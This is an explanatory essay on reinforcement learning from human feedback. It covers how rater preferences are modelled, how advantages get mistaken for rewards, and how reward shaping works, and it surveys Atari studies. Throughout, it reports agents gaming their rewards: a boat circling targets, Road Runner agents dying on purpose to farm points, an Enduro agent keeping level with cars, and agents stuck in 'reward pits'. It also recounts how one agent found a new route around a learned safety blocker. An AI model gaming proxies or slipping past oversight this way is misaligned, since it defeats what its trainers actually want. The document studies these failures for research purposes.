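# Objectives and strategies in human feedback: can people tell an outcome they dislike from a means they dislike?

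## What a person's approval is taken to mean, and why it is ambiguous

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of behaviour. A person, called the rater, compares samples of a system's behaviour and says which is better. A learning algorithm infers what the rater wants from many of these judgements, and further training pushes the system towards it. Developers use the method for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a good backflip by a simulated robot.

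Inferring what a person wants from their feedback requires an assumption about what that feedback means. Someone who disapproves of a system's behaviour may dislike the result or the method, and their disapproval looks the same in both cases. A dislike of the result reflects the person's objective, which is what they want for its own sake, while a dislike of the method concerns the system's strategy.

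Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, whose AI assistant learns her tastes by watching what she chooses. When offered ice cream or vegetables, she takes the vegetables. The assistant can't tell why from that choice alone. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may hate the taste but want to be healthy and believe vegetables are better for that. In the second case, eating vegetables is only a means, or instrumental goal, which she wants for what it leads to. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she wants to be healthy but would rather have ice cream, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

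### Reward, value and advantage

Reinforcement learning has precise terms for this distinction. At each step, the learning system, called the agent, is in some situation, or state s. It takes an action a and reaches a new state s′. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A reward function r gives each step a number meant to express only the objective.

Chess shows how strict that last condition is. In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) gives a player who only wants to win a reward of 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for every other board. Capturing the opponent's queen earns nothing, because players want the queen only insofar as they expect the capture to help them win. In their 1998 textbook on reinforcement learning, which Marklund and colleagues quote, Sutton and Barto warn against putting this kind of knowledge about how to win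 into the reward, since an agent rewarded for subgoals might find a way to achieve them without reaching the real goal.

The usefulness of the captured queen shows up in a different quantity, the value of a state, which is the total reward an agent can expect from there onward. A board on which one side is a queen up has a reward of 0 and a high value. In formulas, if the agent acts as well as possible from state s and collects rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on:

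V(s) = the expected total of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

Q(s, a) = the expected total of r(s, a, s′) + V(s′)

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. A is the action's advantage, which measures how far it falls short of the best available action. The name is slightly misleading, because the advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one.

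### From comparisons to a reward model

Most current practice descends from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). In each round of its procedure, the agent acts under its current policy, and the program cuts the recording into clips of one to two seconds. A rater watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared, in which case the program drops the pair. The contractors in the experiments needed three to five seconds for a typical pair. Between 30 minutes and five hours of their time was enough for each task, and they judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

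From these verdicts the program builds a reward model, a neural network that assigns a number to each observation and action. To predict a verdict, it adds up the numbers over each clip to get a score, S, and puts the two scores into a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp S(A) / [exp S(A) + exp S(B)]

The formula is the logistic function of S(A) − S(B), so only the difference matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

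Fitting the model means adjusting the network to make the rater's verdicts as probable as possible. For each verdict, the program computes a penalty, −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave that choice a probability of 90%, and 2.3 if it gave 10%. The program then changes the network to lower the sum of the penalties. A verdict of "equal" counts half for each clip. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people occasionally slip even on obvious pairs.

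An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to maximize the predicted reward. The improved agent produces new clips for the rater, and the cycle repeats.

All of this rests on the choice of S. Researchers call an assumption about which quantity drives the rater's choice a preference model, and three candidates recur in the literature:

- The partial return is the sum of the rewards earned within the clip, r₁ + … + rₙ. Christiano and colleagues used this one.
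- The regret is the sum of the advantages of the clip's actions with the sign reversed, −(A₁ + … + Aₙ). It is zero if every action was the best available, and raters should prefer the clip with less of it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed it.
- The bootstrapped return is the partial return plus the value that the rater assigns to the state in which the clip ends, r₁ + … + rₙ + V(end). It comes from Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*.

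Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) note in *SP3O* that most of the literature still assumes partial return, including well-known work on language models, where the "clip" is usually a complete answer. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats partial return and regret as the two mainstream options.

### A corridor with five cells

A small example shows how the three quantities differ. An agent moves along a corridor with cells numbered 0 to 4. Each step gives a reward of −1, and entering cell 4 gives an additional 10 and ends the task. The step from cell 3 into cell 4 therefore gives 10 − 1 = 9, so V(3) = 9. Each cell further back requires one more step, so V(2) = 8, V(1) = 7 and V(0) = 6.

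In clip A the agent walks from cell 1 to cell 3, and in clip B it walks from cell 3 to cell 1. Each clip has two steps, each with a reward of −1, so both partial returns are −2. Every step in clip A is the best one available and has an advantage of 0. The first step in clip B takes the agent from cell 3, where its expected return is 9, to cell 2, where its expected return is 8. Including the reward of −1, the step yields 7 instead of 9, an advantage of −2. The second step also has an advantage of −2. The bootstrapped returns are −2 + 9 = 7 for clip A and −2 + 7 = 5 for clip B.

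| Quantity the rater scores | Clip A (1 to 3) | Clip B (3 to 1) | Predicted chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Summed advantages (regret with the sign reversed) | 0 | −4 | 98% |
| Bootstrapped return | 7 | 5 | 88% |

A rater who scored only the rewards earned in the clip would have to choose between A and B at random. A single choice of A is therefore weak evidence, but a rater who keeps choosing A is scoring something else. Knox and colleagues drew a very similar pair of clips in 2022 and suspected that their readers would prefer the agent that makes progress. Researchers have tested what raters do in such cases, using a delivery van on a grid. Scoring each state by its distance from the goal doesn't explain a preference for A either, because both clips pass through the same three cells and so have the same average distance. Assmus and colleagues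 use a case of this sort to argue that evaluators look ahead to what comes after the clip.

Regret and bootstrapped return agree about clips A and B. In a world without chance, regret equals the value of the clip's first state minus its bootstrapped return, so the two measures can disagree when clips start in different states. In clip C, the agent steps from cell 3 back to cell 2 and then forward to cell 3 again. In clip D, it walks from cell 0 to cell 2. Clip C has the higher bootstrapped return, 7 against 6, because it ends nearer the goal. Clip D has the lower regret, 0 against 2, because the agent made no mistake. A rater's choice between C and D therefore depends on whether they are judging where the agent ended up or how well it acted.

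Preference models based on outcomes and those based on regret differ more when chance affects the result. As Knox and colleagues point out, a model that scores outcomes can favour a bad decision with a lucky result, such as buying a lottery ticket that happens to win. A regret-based model still treats the purchase as a mistake. However, it relies on the demanding assumption that the rater can recognise the best action, and Assmus and colleagues object that the rater may not know the best policy.

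The standard procedure infers rewards from a rater's preferences, assuming that the rater added up the rewards within each clip. Suppose a rater who instead judges by regret prefers A to B about 98% of the time. Under the procedure's assumption, a gap of four points in score would explain that. Each clip has two steps, so the reward model assigns a step to the right two points more than a step to the left. Rewards of 0 for right and −2 for left fit perfectly, and they are exactly the advantages. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that, in general, if people judge by regret and the algorithm assumes partial return, the learned function approximates the advantage, and the algorithm then treats it as a reward.

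The rater wanted the agent in cell 4. The reward model has recorded a dislike of walking left.

### Why the mistake can stay hidden

An agent trained on that reward model will still walk right and reach cell 4. This follows from a 1999 theorem about a practice called shaping.

Shaping means giving an agent extra reward for progress so that it learns faster, but it backfires when done carelessly. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's account of a simulated bicycle they rewarded in 1998 for driving towards a goal. They set no penalty for driving away from the goal, so the agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The same thing happens in the corridor with a bonus of 3 for each step to the right. Going from cell 2 to cell 3 now earns 2 points and going back loses 1, so the agent can gain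 a point on every round trip indefinitely.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which bonuses are safe. Give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, with zero for any state that ends the task. Then add to the reward of each step the change in potential:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The factor γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 by which many tasks multiply rewards for each step of delay. In the corridor it is 1. The formula works because the bonuses cancel. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the agent receives Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), then Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂), so each potential added at one step is subtracted at the next. Only −Φ(s₀) remains at the end of the task, and it depends on the starting point, not on what the agent did. With a discount, the later terms shrink but still cancel. Shaping therefore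 changes the totals of all policies by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. For single actions, Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). All the actions available in a state lose the same amount, so their order doesn't change.

If the potential of cells 0 to 3 is three times the cell's number and the potential of cell 4 is zero, the agent again gets 3 extra for a step to the right, but it now loses 3 for a step back and loses the accumulated 9 on entering cell 4. The direct route from cell 0 earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 6, the same as without shaping. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without more knowledge of the environment, no other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, is guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

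The advantage is a shaped reward of the kind that leaves the best policy unchanged. If the value function is used as the potential, then in a world without chance the shaped reward of a step is r + V(s′) − V(s), which is the definition of the advantage. So an agent trained on exact advantages as if they were rewards still ends up with the best policy, and it learns easily because the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward. Knox and colleagues offered this in 2023 as a reason why methods built on partial return work so well even though they rest on a doubtful account of how people judge. Christiano and colleagues had seen a hint of this earlier, when their agents did better on some tasks with human comparisons than with the true reward. They suggested that people might be supplying a better-shaped reward.

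The cancellation only happens over a complete run. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) restates the condition that the task must go on forever or finish in a state that the agent never leaves. A clip stops partway through the task, so its score still includes the leftover potential, Φ(end) − Φ(start). The true reward and its shaped version can therefore rank clips A and B differently, even though the same behaviour is optimal under both over a whole task.

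This protection is weaker than it sounds, because a reward model only approximates the advantages. Comparisons between clips of equal length determine the two-point difference between the rewards for moving right and left, but not their overall level. Rewards of 2 for right and 0 for left fit the rater's judgments just as well as 0 and −2, but with them the agent does best by moving back and forth and never finishing. An Atari agent that learned to wait at the top of a ladder had a related fault.

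### When the readings part

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. They consider this ambiguity harmless if every reward function that fits would lead to the same result in the intended use. The true reward and the exact advantage meet this condition for an agent that stays in the environment where people judged it, but they can fail to meet it in other environments.

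Suppose a wall now separates cell 2 from cell 3, and a new passage leads from the left end of cell 0 into cell 4. An agent in cell 2 with the true reward function goes left, reaches cell 4 in three steps and collects 7. An agent whose reward is the list of old advantages gets 0 for every push to the right and a loss for every step to the left, so it pushes against the new wall forever.

This is consistent with the theorem, because Ng and colleagues' bonus depends on where a step actually leads, whereas the list has one number for each cell and direction, based on the old layout. For this reason, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the advantage as a valid but "heavily *entangled*" reward. They worked with expert demonstrations rather than judgments of clips, but the ambiguity is the same. In several of their experiments,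 agents trained on such a reward merely mimicked the expert and failed once the environment changed.

Their remedy was to make the learned reward depend only on the agent's state, not on the action it takes. They proved that if the true reward also has that form, and the environment meets a technical condition, an agent following the learned reward will behave correctly however the world changes. This works for the corridor, but not as a general answer, because a reward that ignores actions cannot represent a person's objection to the action itself. If the rater marked clip B down because someone is asleep at the left end of the corridor, for example, then the agent that turned round and took the new passage did exactly what the rater had objected to.

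More verdicts of the same kind would not reveal which rater is giving them, but a change in the world might. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes how psychologists use such changes to tell a goal from a habit. They let a rat learn where the water is in a maze, move the water, and see whether the rat still runs to the old place. The paper also points out that a goal combines with new knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that stretching helps. Alice's assistant could try something similar by offering her an ice cream as healthy as the vegetables.

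## Lives lost in Atari games

Video games keep a score, so researchers can compare what a rater rewards with what the game rewards. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained some agents on people's judgments and others on judgments computed from the score. In Montezuma's Revenge, training worked with the computed judgments but failed with the human ones, partly because people penalised the agent for dying, which the score does not do.

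### Human raters against the score

The study covered nine games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. It included the last three because they are hard to explore, and an agent struggles to do well in them without demonstrations from a skilled player. To leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to a door. In the main set-up, agents therefore began by imitating recorded games by an expert game tester, then learned from comparisons of clips using the method Christiano and colleagues had introduced.

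Each clip lasted 25 of the agent's steps, or about 1.7 seconds. The longest schedule had 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest at a falling rate over 50 million steps. Other runs used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many. At the authors' assumed rate of 750 comparisons an hour, a person needs about nine hours for the longest schedule and sees less than 1% of what the agent does.

In most runs, a program called the "synthetic oracle" took the place of a human rater and chose whichever clip earned more points. In some runs, human contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning chose instead, with either the full schedule or half of it. Every agent was measured by its game score. Agents trained on human choices scored higher than those trained on the program's choices only in Beamrider. They scored about the same in most games, and clearly lower in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's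 Revenge.

Ibarz and colleagues consider four possible causes of a bad result: the reward model may fit the verdicts badly, the agent may fail to maximize the predicted reward, human raters may make mistakes in their verdicts, and human raters may want something other than points. To find out which applied, the researchers took finished reward models and plotted predicted reward against points earned over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the two agree, the plot is a straight line. In Enduro, the models trained on human and synthetic verdicts both came close to a straight line. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human-trained model did not match the score, which the researchers attribute to both mistaken verdicts and the penalty for dying.

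The human raters made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their verdicts. When the synthetic rater erred at similar rates, performance fell only a little in most games but sharply in Montezuma's Revenge, probably because points are rare in that game. In most pairs neither clip earns anything, so the correct verdict is a tie, and only a few pairs carry information about the score. Suppose 50 pairs in 1,000 include a clip with points, and a rater errs on 5% of all pairs by picking the wrong clip or by picking one where there should be a tie. The rater would produce about 48 correct preferences and about 50 false ones.

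A dislike of dying changes the data in another way. If one agent dies and neither scores, the synthetic rater records a tie, but a person who dislikes dying picks the survivor. Beginners often die and rarely score, so a reward model trained on that person's choices may learn more about death than about points. According to the authors, the result was a "passive policy".

Suppose an agent tries for a treasure worth 100 points, gets it once in ten attempts and dies in the other nine. Going by the score alone, each attempt is worth 10 points on average. With a penalty of 60 points for each death, the average falls to 10 − 54 = −44, which is worse than the 0 points the agent gets for standing still. The agent therefore stops trying before it has practised enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

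It is unknown how much of the failure came from the penalty and how much from mistakes. The experiments included only one human-trained reward model per game, and they tested the effect of mistakes separately but not the effect of the penalty. Testing the penalty alone would have required a synthetic rater that made no mistakes and marked down every lost life.

In Pong and Breakout, raters gave hitting the ball priority over scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Breakout, the player loses a life when the ball is dropped.

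### What the agents and the raters knew about lives

In most Atari experiments, the agent receives a signal when a game ends, and often when it loses a life. Christiano and colleagues removed both signals in 2017 because they reveal part of the task. If an agent can't earn any more reward after an event, it has a reason to avoid that event, even if no rater has objected to it. Christiano and colleagues wanted human feedback to be the agent's only guidance, so they also painted over the score on the screen, as did Ibarz and colleagues.

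The games still ended and restarted, but to the agent they were one endless game. (The description of standard settings in the 2017 paper's appendix still lists a lost life as the end of an episode.) Without the signals, the agent had no indication that losing its last life mattered, so in both studies the synthetic rater applied a penalty at the end of each game, except in Pong. Neither paper explains the exception, but a game of Pong can end with the agent winning.

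This penalty applied only to the end of the game, so the synthetic rater was indifferent to the loss of any earlier life. Even the final penalty was sometimes too small to matter. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that has to surface for air. Ibarz and colleagues' agents never learned to surface, because the extra time for shooting enemies outweighed the penalty for running out of air. With synthetic verdicts they averaged about 500 points, against 12,400 for the same algorithm trained on the actual score, though the second agent had the advantage of seeing the reward at every step. Ibarz and colleagues also attribute the poor performance to the rater's comparisons, which convey poorly that bringing divers to the surface earns far more points than shooting does.

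Christiano and colleagues print in full the written instructions they gave the contractors who rated the clips. The contractors first played the game for five minutes. Their central instruction was "Look at the clips and select the one in which better things happen." They were to judge only actions they could "actually witness in the clip" and to disregard how the agent had got into its situation. They were also told that "it doesn't matter if one agent has more lives". A short guide to each game listed good and bad events. In Space Invaders, shooting enemy ships was good and letting one's own ship get shot was "very bad".

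According to a list of questions and answers for raters, they were to treat the agent's performance as average if it had died before the clip began. If they saw it die, or thought that one frame might show it dying, they were to consider the clip "definitely bad".

These instructions mostly ask for the partial return, the sum of what happens within the clip. A rater who follows them ignores the future, including the number of lives left, which determines how much a death will lower the later score. But they also treat death as bad, although a death does not in itself lower the score in these games. So the contractors who penalised death in the second study may simply have been following instructions. Ibarz and colleagues say that they instructed their raters, like those of 2017, to judge only the visible outcome. They do not say whether the answer about death was part of the instructions,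 and the 2017 guide has no entry for Montezuma's Revenge. Their own explanation is that the rater "tries to shape the reward by punishing deaths", that is, penalises them to help the agent learn, but the verdicts alone cannot establish that motive.

Later instructions have encouraged raters to think about means. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback, asks which clip is "more helpful for achieving the goal of the agent", and has Atari raters play for at least ten minutes beforehand. A rater could reasonably answer that question by considering what the agent will do next. Experiments are needed to tell whether changing the wording changes people's judgements.

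### Three reasons to mark down a death

A rater who marks down a clip because the agent dies in it may have any of three reasons:

- Death is bad in itself. The rater would give up points to avoid it, so it belongs in the reward function.
- Death costs future points. The rater cares only about the score and expects the agent to earn less with fewer lives. The loss shows up in the value of the state after the death.
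- Death shows poor play. The rater thinks that a better player would have avoided it, which is a judgement about the advantage of the agent's actions.

The reward models in both studies would record all three the same way. They received only the last four screen images, not the agent's action, so they could attach the penalty only to what a death looks like on the screen.

Well-chosen clips could distinguish between the reasons. In the table below, the rater compares each clip with an otherwise similar one in which nothing goes wrong. For the second and third reasons, the rater wants only points.

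| What the clip shows | Death is bad in itself | Death costs future points | Death shows poor play |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careless death early in the game, on the last life | Marks it down | Marks it down | Marks it down |
| A death in the final second of a timed game, with no points in reach | Marks it down | Does not mind | Does not mind |
| An early death on the last life that no action could have prevented | Marks it down | Marks it down | Does not mind |
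| A reckless leap that happens to land safely | Does not mind | Does not mind | Marks it down |

Most clips that a rater sees resemble the first row, where the answer is the same whatever the rater's reason. Another test would be to show a rater the same death twice, once when the agent has one life and once when it has five. A rater who worries about future points should object more strongly when the agent has one life, while a rater who finds death bad in itself has no reason to. The 2017 instructions to raters described the number of lives as irrelevant, which ruled out this test.

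### When a life is worth spending

Suppose a game lasts 120 steps and the player has three lives. A safe route to a treasure takes 60 steps and earns 100 points. A shortcut takes 40 steps and earns the same 100 points, but the player loses a life at the end and starts again. An agent can take the safe route twice and earn 200 points, or take the shortcut three times and earn 300, losing its last life just as the time runs out.

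Now suppose raters marked down every death they saw, and the reward model learned a penalty of 60 points per life. The three shortcuts are then worth 300 − 180 = 120 points and the two safe trips are still worth 200, so the agent trained on this model takes the safe route. Any penalty above 33⅓ points per life would have the same effect.

If the raters think a death is bad in itself, and about as bad as losing 60 points, the agent is doing what they want. An agent trained on the score would have lost three lives to gain 100 points, which the raters would consider too few. But if the raters want points and dislike death because it usually leads to fewer of them, the penalty has made the agent worse at what they want.

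In this example the deaths don't reduce the points the agent can still earn. After the first shortcut it has 80 steps and two lives, enough for two more shortcuts, and it would have no time to use a third life. A death does reduce them when lives are scarce. An agent with 80 steps and two lives can still earn 200 points, but if it dies by accident, it has one life left and can earn only 100. With three lives, it could have the same accident and still earn 200. A rater who ignores the number of lives cannot tell a death that loses 100 points from one that loses none, and a fixed penalty of 60 is wrong in both cases.

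An agent trained on the score over whole games doesn't need a penalty to learn how much losing a life lowers its score, because it scores fewer points after losing a life it needed. If the reward model also subtracts points for the death, the agent's total reward counts the same loss twice.

By the theorem on shaping, the penalty would be harmless if the agent had a potential of 60 for each life it has left and zero when the game is over. It would lose 60 with each death, as before, but also 60 for every unused life at the end of the game. Both strategies would then lose 180 in total, leaving the shortcuts with 120 points and the safe trips with 20, so the shortcuts would keep their lead of 100. But a rater has no reason to penalize an agent for finishing a game with lives to spare.

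In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents by evolution, a method that makes random changes to many copies of a policy and combines the ones that score best. They let games continue after the first death to allow strategies that span several lives. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of blocks, one agent stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it and jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died too, and the points for killing it were enough to earn the agent an extra life. The agent then repeated this over and over. These deaths did not reduce the agent's future points, so a rater who still objected to them would have to dislike death itself or the agent's neglect of the level.

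*First return, then explore* (2020) describes an agent that learned to sacrifice lives in Montezuma's Revenge to get past hazards or return more quickly to the entrance of a room. The game has no penalty for losing a life, so this was a sensible way to earn points, except that a bug in the game prevented players on their last life from advancing to the next level. The agent often reached the treasure room on its last life, so the researchers ended each training game at the first death.

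### Road Runner

The best-known agent that died for points played Road Runner, a game in which the player runs from a coyote, eats birdseed and tries to knock the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes how agents learn to kill themselves at a precise moment on Level 1 so that they repeat part of that level, where they earn more points than they would on Level 2.

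This works only because the agent plays Level 2 badly and would need a long time to master it. The authors note that a human player would never get stuck in such a habit. Dying earns the agent more points at its current skill, but it would be a mistake for a player who had mastered Level 2. A rater would therefore approve of the death if they counted the points this agent was about to earn, but not if they compared it with the best possible play.

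Saunders and colleagues studied a different problem: how to train an agent without letting it cause a single catastrophe. Researchers don't normally care if their Atari agents die millions of times during training, so Saunders and colleagues declared that losing a life on Level 1 was a catastrophe, whatever it earned, which in effect made death bad in itself. A person watched the agent for four and a half hours and blocked any action that was about to lead to a death. A neural network trained on the person's decisions then took over.

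The first version of this network stopped the usual trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The network probably missed the danger because the position looked unlike its training examples. The authors spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and trained the network again, which cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

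They also tried a penalty without blocking. They set it so high that no later reward could make up for a death, but the agent still died occasionally. An agent can therefore make fatal mistakes even when the penalty is large enough that it should always prefer to avoid death.

### Treating a lost life as the end of the game

Atari researchers trained agents to avoid losing lives before anyone asked raters about it. In 2015 the developers of the Deep Q-Network (DQN), the first system to match people at many Atari games, ended a training episode whenever the agent lost a life. The game continued, but the agent's estimate of future points included none from after the death.

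Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, explain that almost all Atari rewards are positive, so telling the agent that it can earn nothing more after a death amounts to telling it to avoid death "at all costs". In their tests, an agent with this rule did much better at Seaquest throughout training. In Breakout it improved faster at first, but an agent without the rule reached similar, more variable scores about halfway through. They thought the rule reasonable because they found it hard to imagine a situation in which losing a life would be the best policy. Agents playing Q\*bert and Montezuma's Revenge later found such situations.

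The rule treats every death as the last one. In the treasure example, an agent that has just taken its first shortcut can still earn 200 points. The rule counts those points as lost, which amounts to a penalty of 200 for that death, more than three times the raters' penalty. The agent will therefore prefer the safe route even if its developers want only points.

Tests of the rule have had mixed results. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) reports that it helped in some games but lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge. After 200 million frames, an agent with a bonus for exploring averaged 1,127 points when episodes ended only at the end of the game, and 142.5 when they ended at every death. These runs used game software that sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random. Without this randomness, the average was 273.7 with or without the rule. Castro,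 Moitra and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine*, also found that the rule helped in some of the simpler games, but they left it off by default in the research software they were introducing.

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) recommended ending episodes only when the game is over, not whenever the agent loses a life. They acknowledged that agents trained on whole games often have trouble learning what a lost life means. But they doubted the benefit of ending episodes at each lost life, and objected that it gives the agent information about particular games that a general learner should do without.

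Researchers have followed this advice unevenly. Gymnasium, a widely used set of training environments, leaves the rule off and cites the advice in its documentation. Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers* switch it on. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) finds the same split among other software packages and shows that the setting can greatly affect an agent's performance. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still calls the rule the standard Atari convention. In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents play until they have lost all their lives, but a single lost life ends the episode for the "task critic", which estimates future points.

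## Rewarded progress that becomes the goal: the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

Raters who mark an agent down for dying also tend to give it credit for getting closer to something they want. This sometimes helps a lot, as in the racing game Enduro, where the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that starts out driving at random hardly ever overtakes one, so Christiano and colleagues' algorithm struggled even with the true score, and also with comparisons computed from it. With human raters it did better, reaching about the level of DQN. Christiano and colleagues explain that the raters tended to reward "any progress towards passing cars", so the agent began to earn reward before it had overtaken anyone.

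Human feedback also worked better than the score with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that has to run to the right. Raters were told to prefer an upright robot to a fallen one, and to judge by speed only when both were upright or both had fallen. After 700 comparisons, the agent trained on their choices clearly outperformed one trained on the same number of synthetic comparisons based on the score. The task's reward function already included a bonus for staying upright, but that hand-written bonus was less useful.

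The evidence is thin, because each of these results with human raters comes from a single run. The shaping in Ant was also the researchers' idea, since they told raters to reward standing up. The Enduro raters were told to judge only what they saw in the clip, and they decided themselves to give credit for approaching a car.

An agent that earned reward just for being near other cars could have abused that credit by staying level with them and never overtaking. In a separate experiment, Christiano and colleagues rated an Enduro agent for keeping level with other cars, and after about 1,300 comparisons it drove almost exactly even with them for much of the game.

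### Agents that stop short

Designers who write rewards for progress by hand have run into this problem. OpenAI's 2016 blog post *Faulty reward functions* describes a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. An agent playing the game found a place where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It never finished the race but scored 20% more than human players on average.

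Ibarz and colleagues saw similar behaviour with learned rewards in their Atari study. Normally their reward model and their agent learned together, with new verdicts arriving throughout. To test the reward models on their own, the researchers froze the one from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than with joint training, even though it had a finished reward model from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the predicted reward rose as the real score collapsed.

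Videos of the agents show what went wrong. According to OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration*, the route to the key in the game's first room ends with a ladder. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, it paced left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and missed when it jumped. In Hero, it kept firing shots that narrowly missed a spider.

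Ibarz and colleagues report a related problem in the runs with human raters. They had expected human feedback to work well in games that are hard to explore, because a person can encourage a promising route before it earns points. The raters did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this produced what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent got trapped in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

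### A model with three states

Marklund and colleagues built a small model of how an agent gets stuck in this way. The agent has three possible states: a common state, where it earns 0; a waypoint, where it loses 1; and a goal, where it earns a large reward, M. They call the waypoint the "instrumental goal" and the goal the "terminal goal". At each step the agent chooses to move or to stay. When it tries to move out of the common state, it reaches the waypoint with a small probability ε and otherwise remains where it is. From the waypoint, moving always takes it to the goal, but it can also stay there indefinitely. From the goal it always returns to the common state.

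The person wants the highest average reward per step over an endless run. With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the waypoint and one at the goal before starting again. Each round takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, so the average reward per step is 19/102, or about 0.19, the highest any policy can achieve. The worst policy is to go to the waypoint and stay there, which averages −1.

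Suppose the learned reward function is correct about the common state and the goal, but gives the waypoint a reward of w instead of −1. An agent that stays at the waypoint earns w per step, while one that keeps going round earns an average of (20 + w)/102 per step. Staying is better if 102w is more than 20 + w, or w is more than 20/101, which is about 0.2. So a waypoint reward only a hundredth as large as the goal reward is enough to keep the agent at the waypoint permanently. Its average true reward per step then falls from 0.19 to −1.

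The result doesn't depend much on averaging over an endless run. With the discount of 0.99 per step that Ibarz and colleagues' agents used, the threshold in the example rises to about 0.39, still only a fiftieth of the reward at the goal.

### How much conflation it takes

A reward function that pays for being at the waypoint has absorbed some of the waypoint's value. Marklund and colleagues call this conflation and measure its degree, β. A learned reward function r̂ conflates reward and value with degree β if, apart from its scale and a constant added to every state,

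r̂(s) = (1 − β) r(s) + β V(s)

where β is greater than 0 and at most 1. At β = 1, the learned reward is simply the value function.

The total reward in an endless task can be infinite, so V here is a relative value. It sums an optimal agent's rewards from a state onward, after subtracting the agent's long-run average reward from each one, and only the differences between states matter. An agent that starts at the waypoint instead of in the common state saves 100 steps of waiting. The average reward per step is 0.186, so the waypoint's value is 18.6 higher than the common state's. The goal's value is 19.8 higher than the common state's. The waypoint has the lowest reward of the three states but almost the same value as the goal.

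The table shows what happens in the example as conflation increases, with the learned reward in the common state set to 0.

| Degree of conflation | Learned reward at the waypoint (average from staying there) | Learned reward at the goal | Average learned reward from going round | Best policy under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | 20.0 | 0.19 | Go round |
| 5% | −0.02 | 20.0 | 0.20 | Go round |
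| 7% | 0.37 | 20.0 | 0.20 | Stay at the waypoint |
| 50% | 8.81 | 19.9 | 0.28 | Stay at the waypoint |
| 100% | 18.63 | 19.8 | 0.38 | Stay at the waypoint |

The change comes at about 6%, because for large M and small ε the threshold is roughly 1/M + ε, here 0.05 + 0.01. If the goal were worth 1,000 and the agent had a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaving the common state, a degree of 0.2% would be enough.

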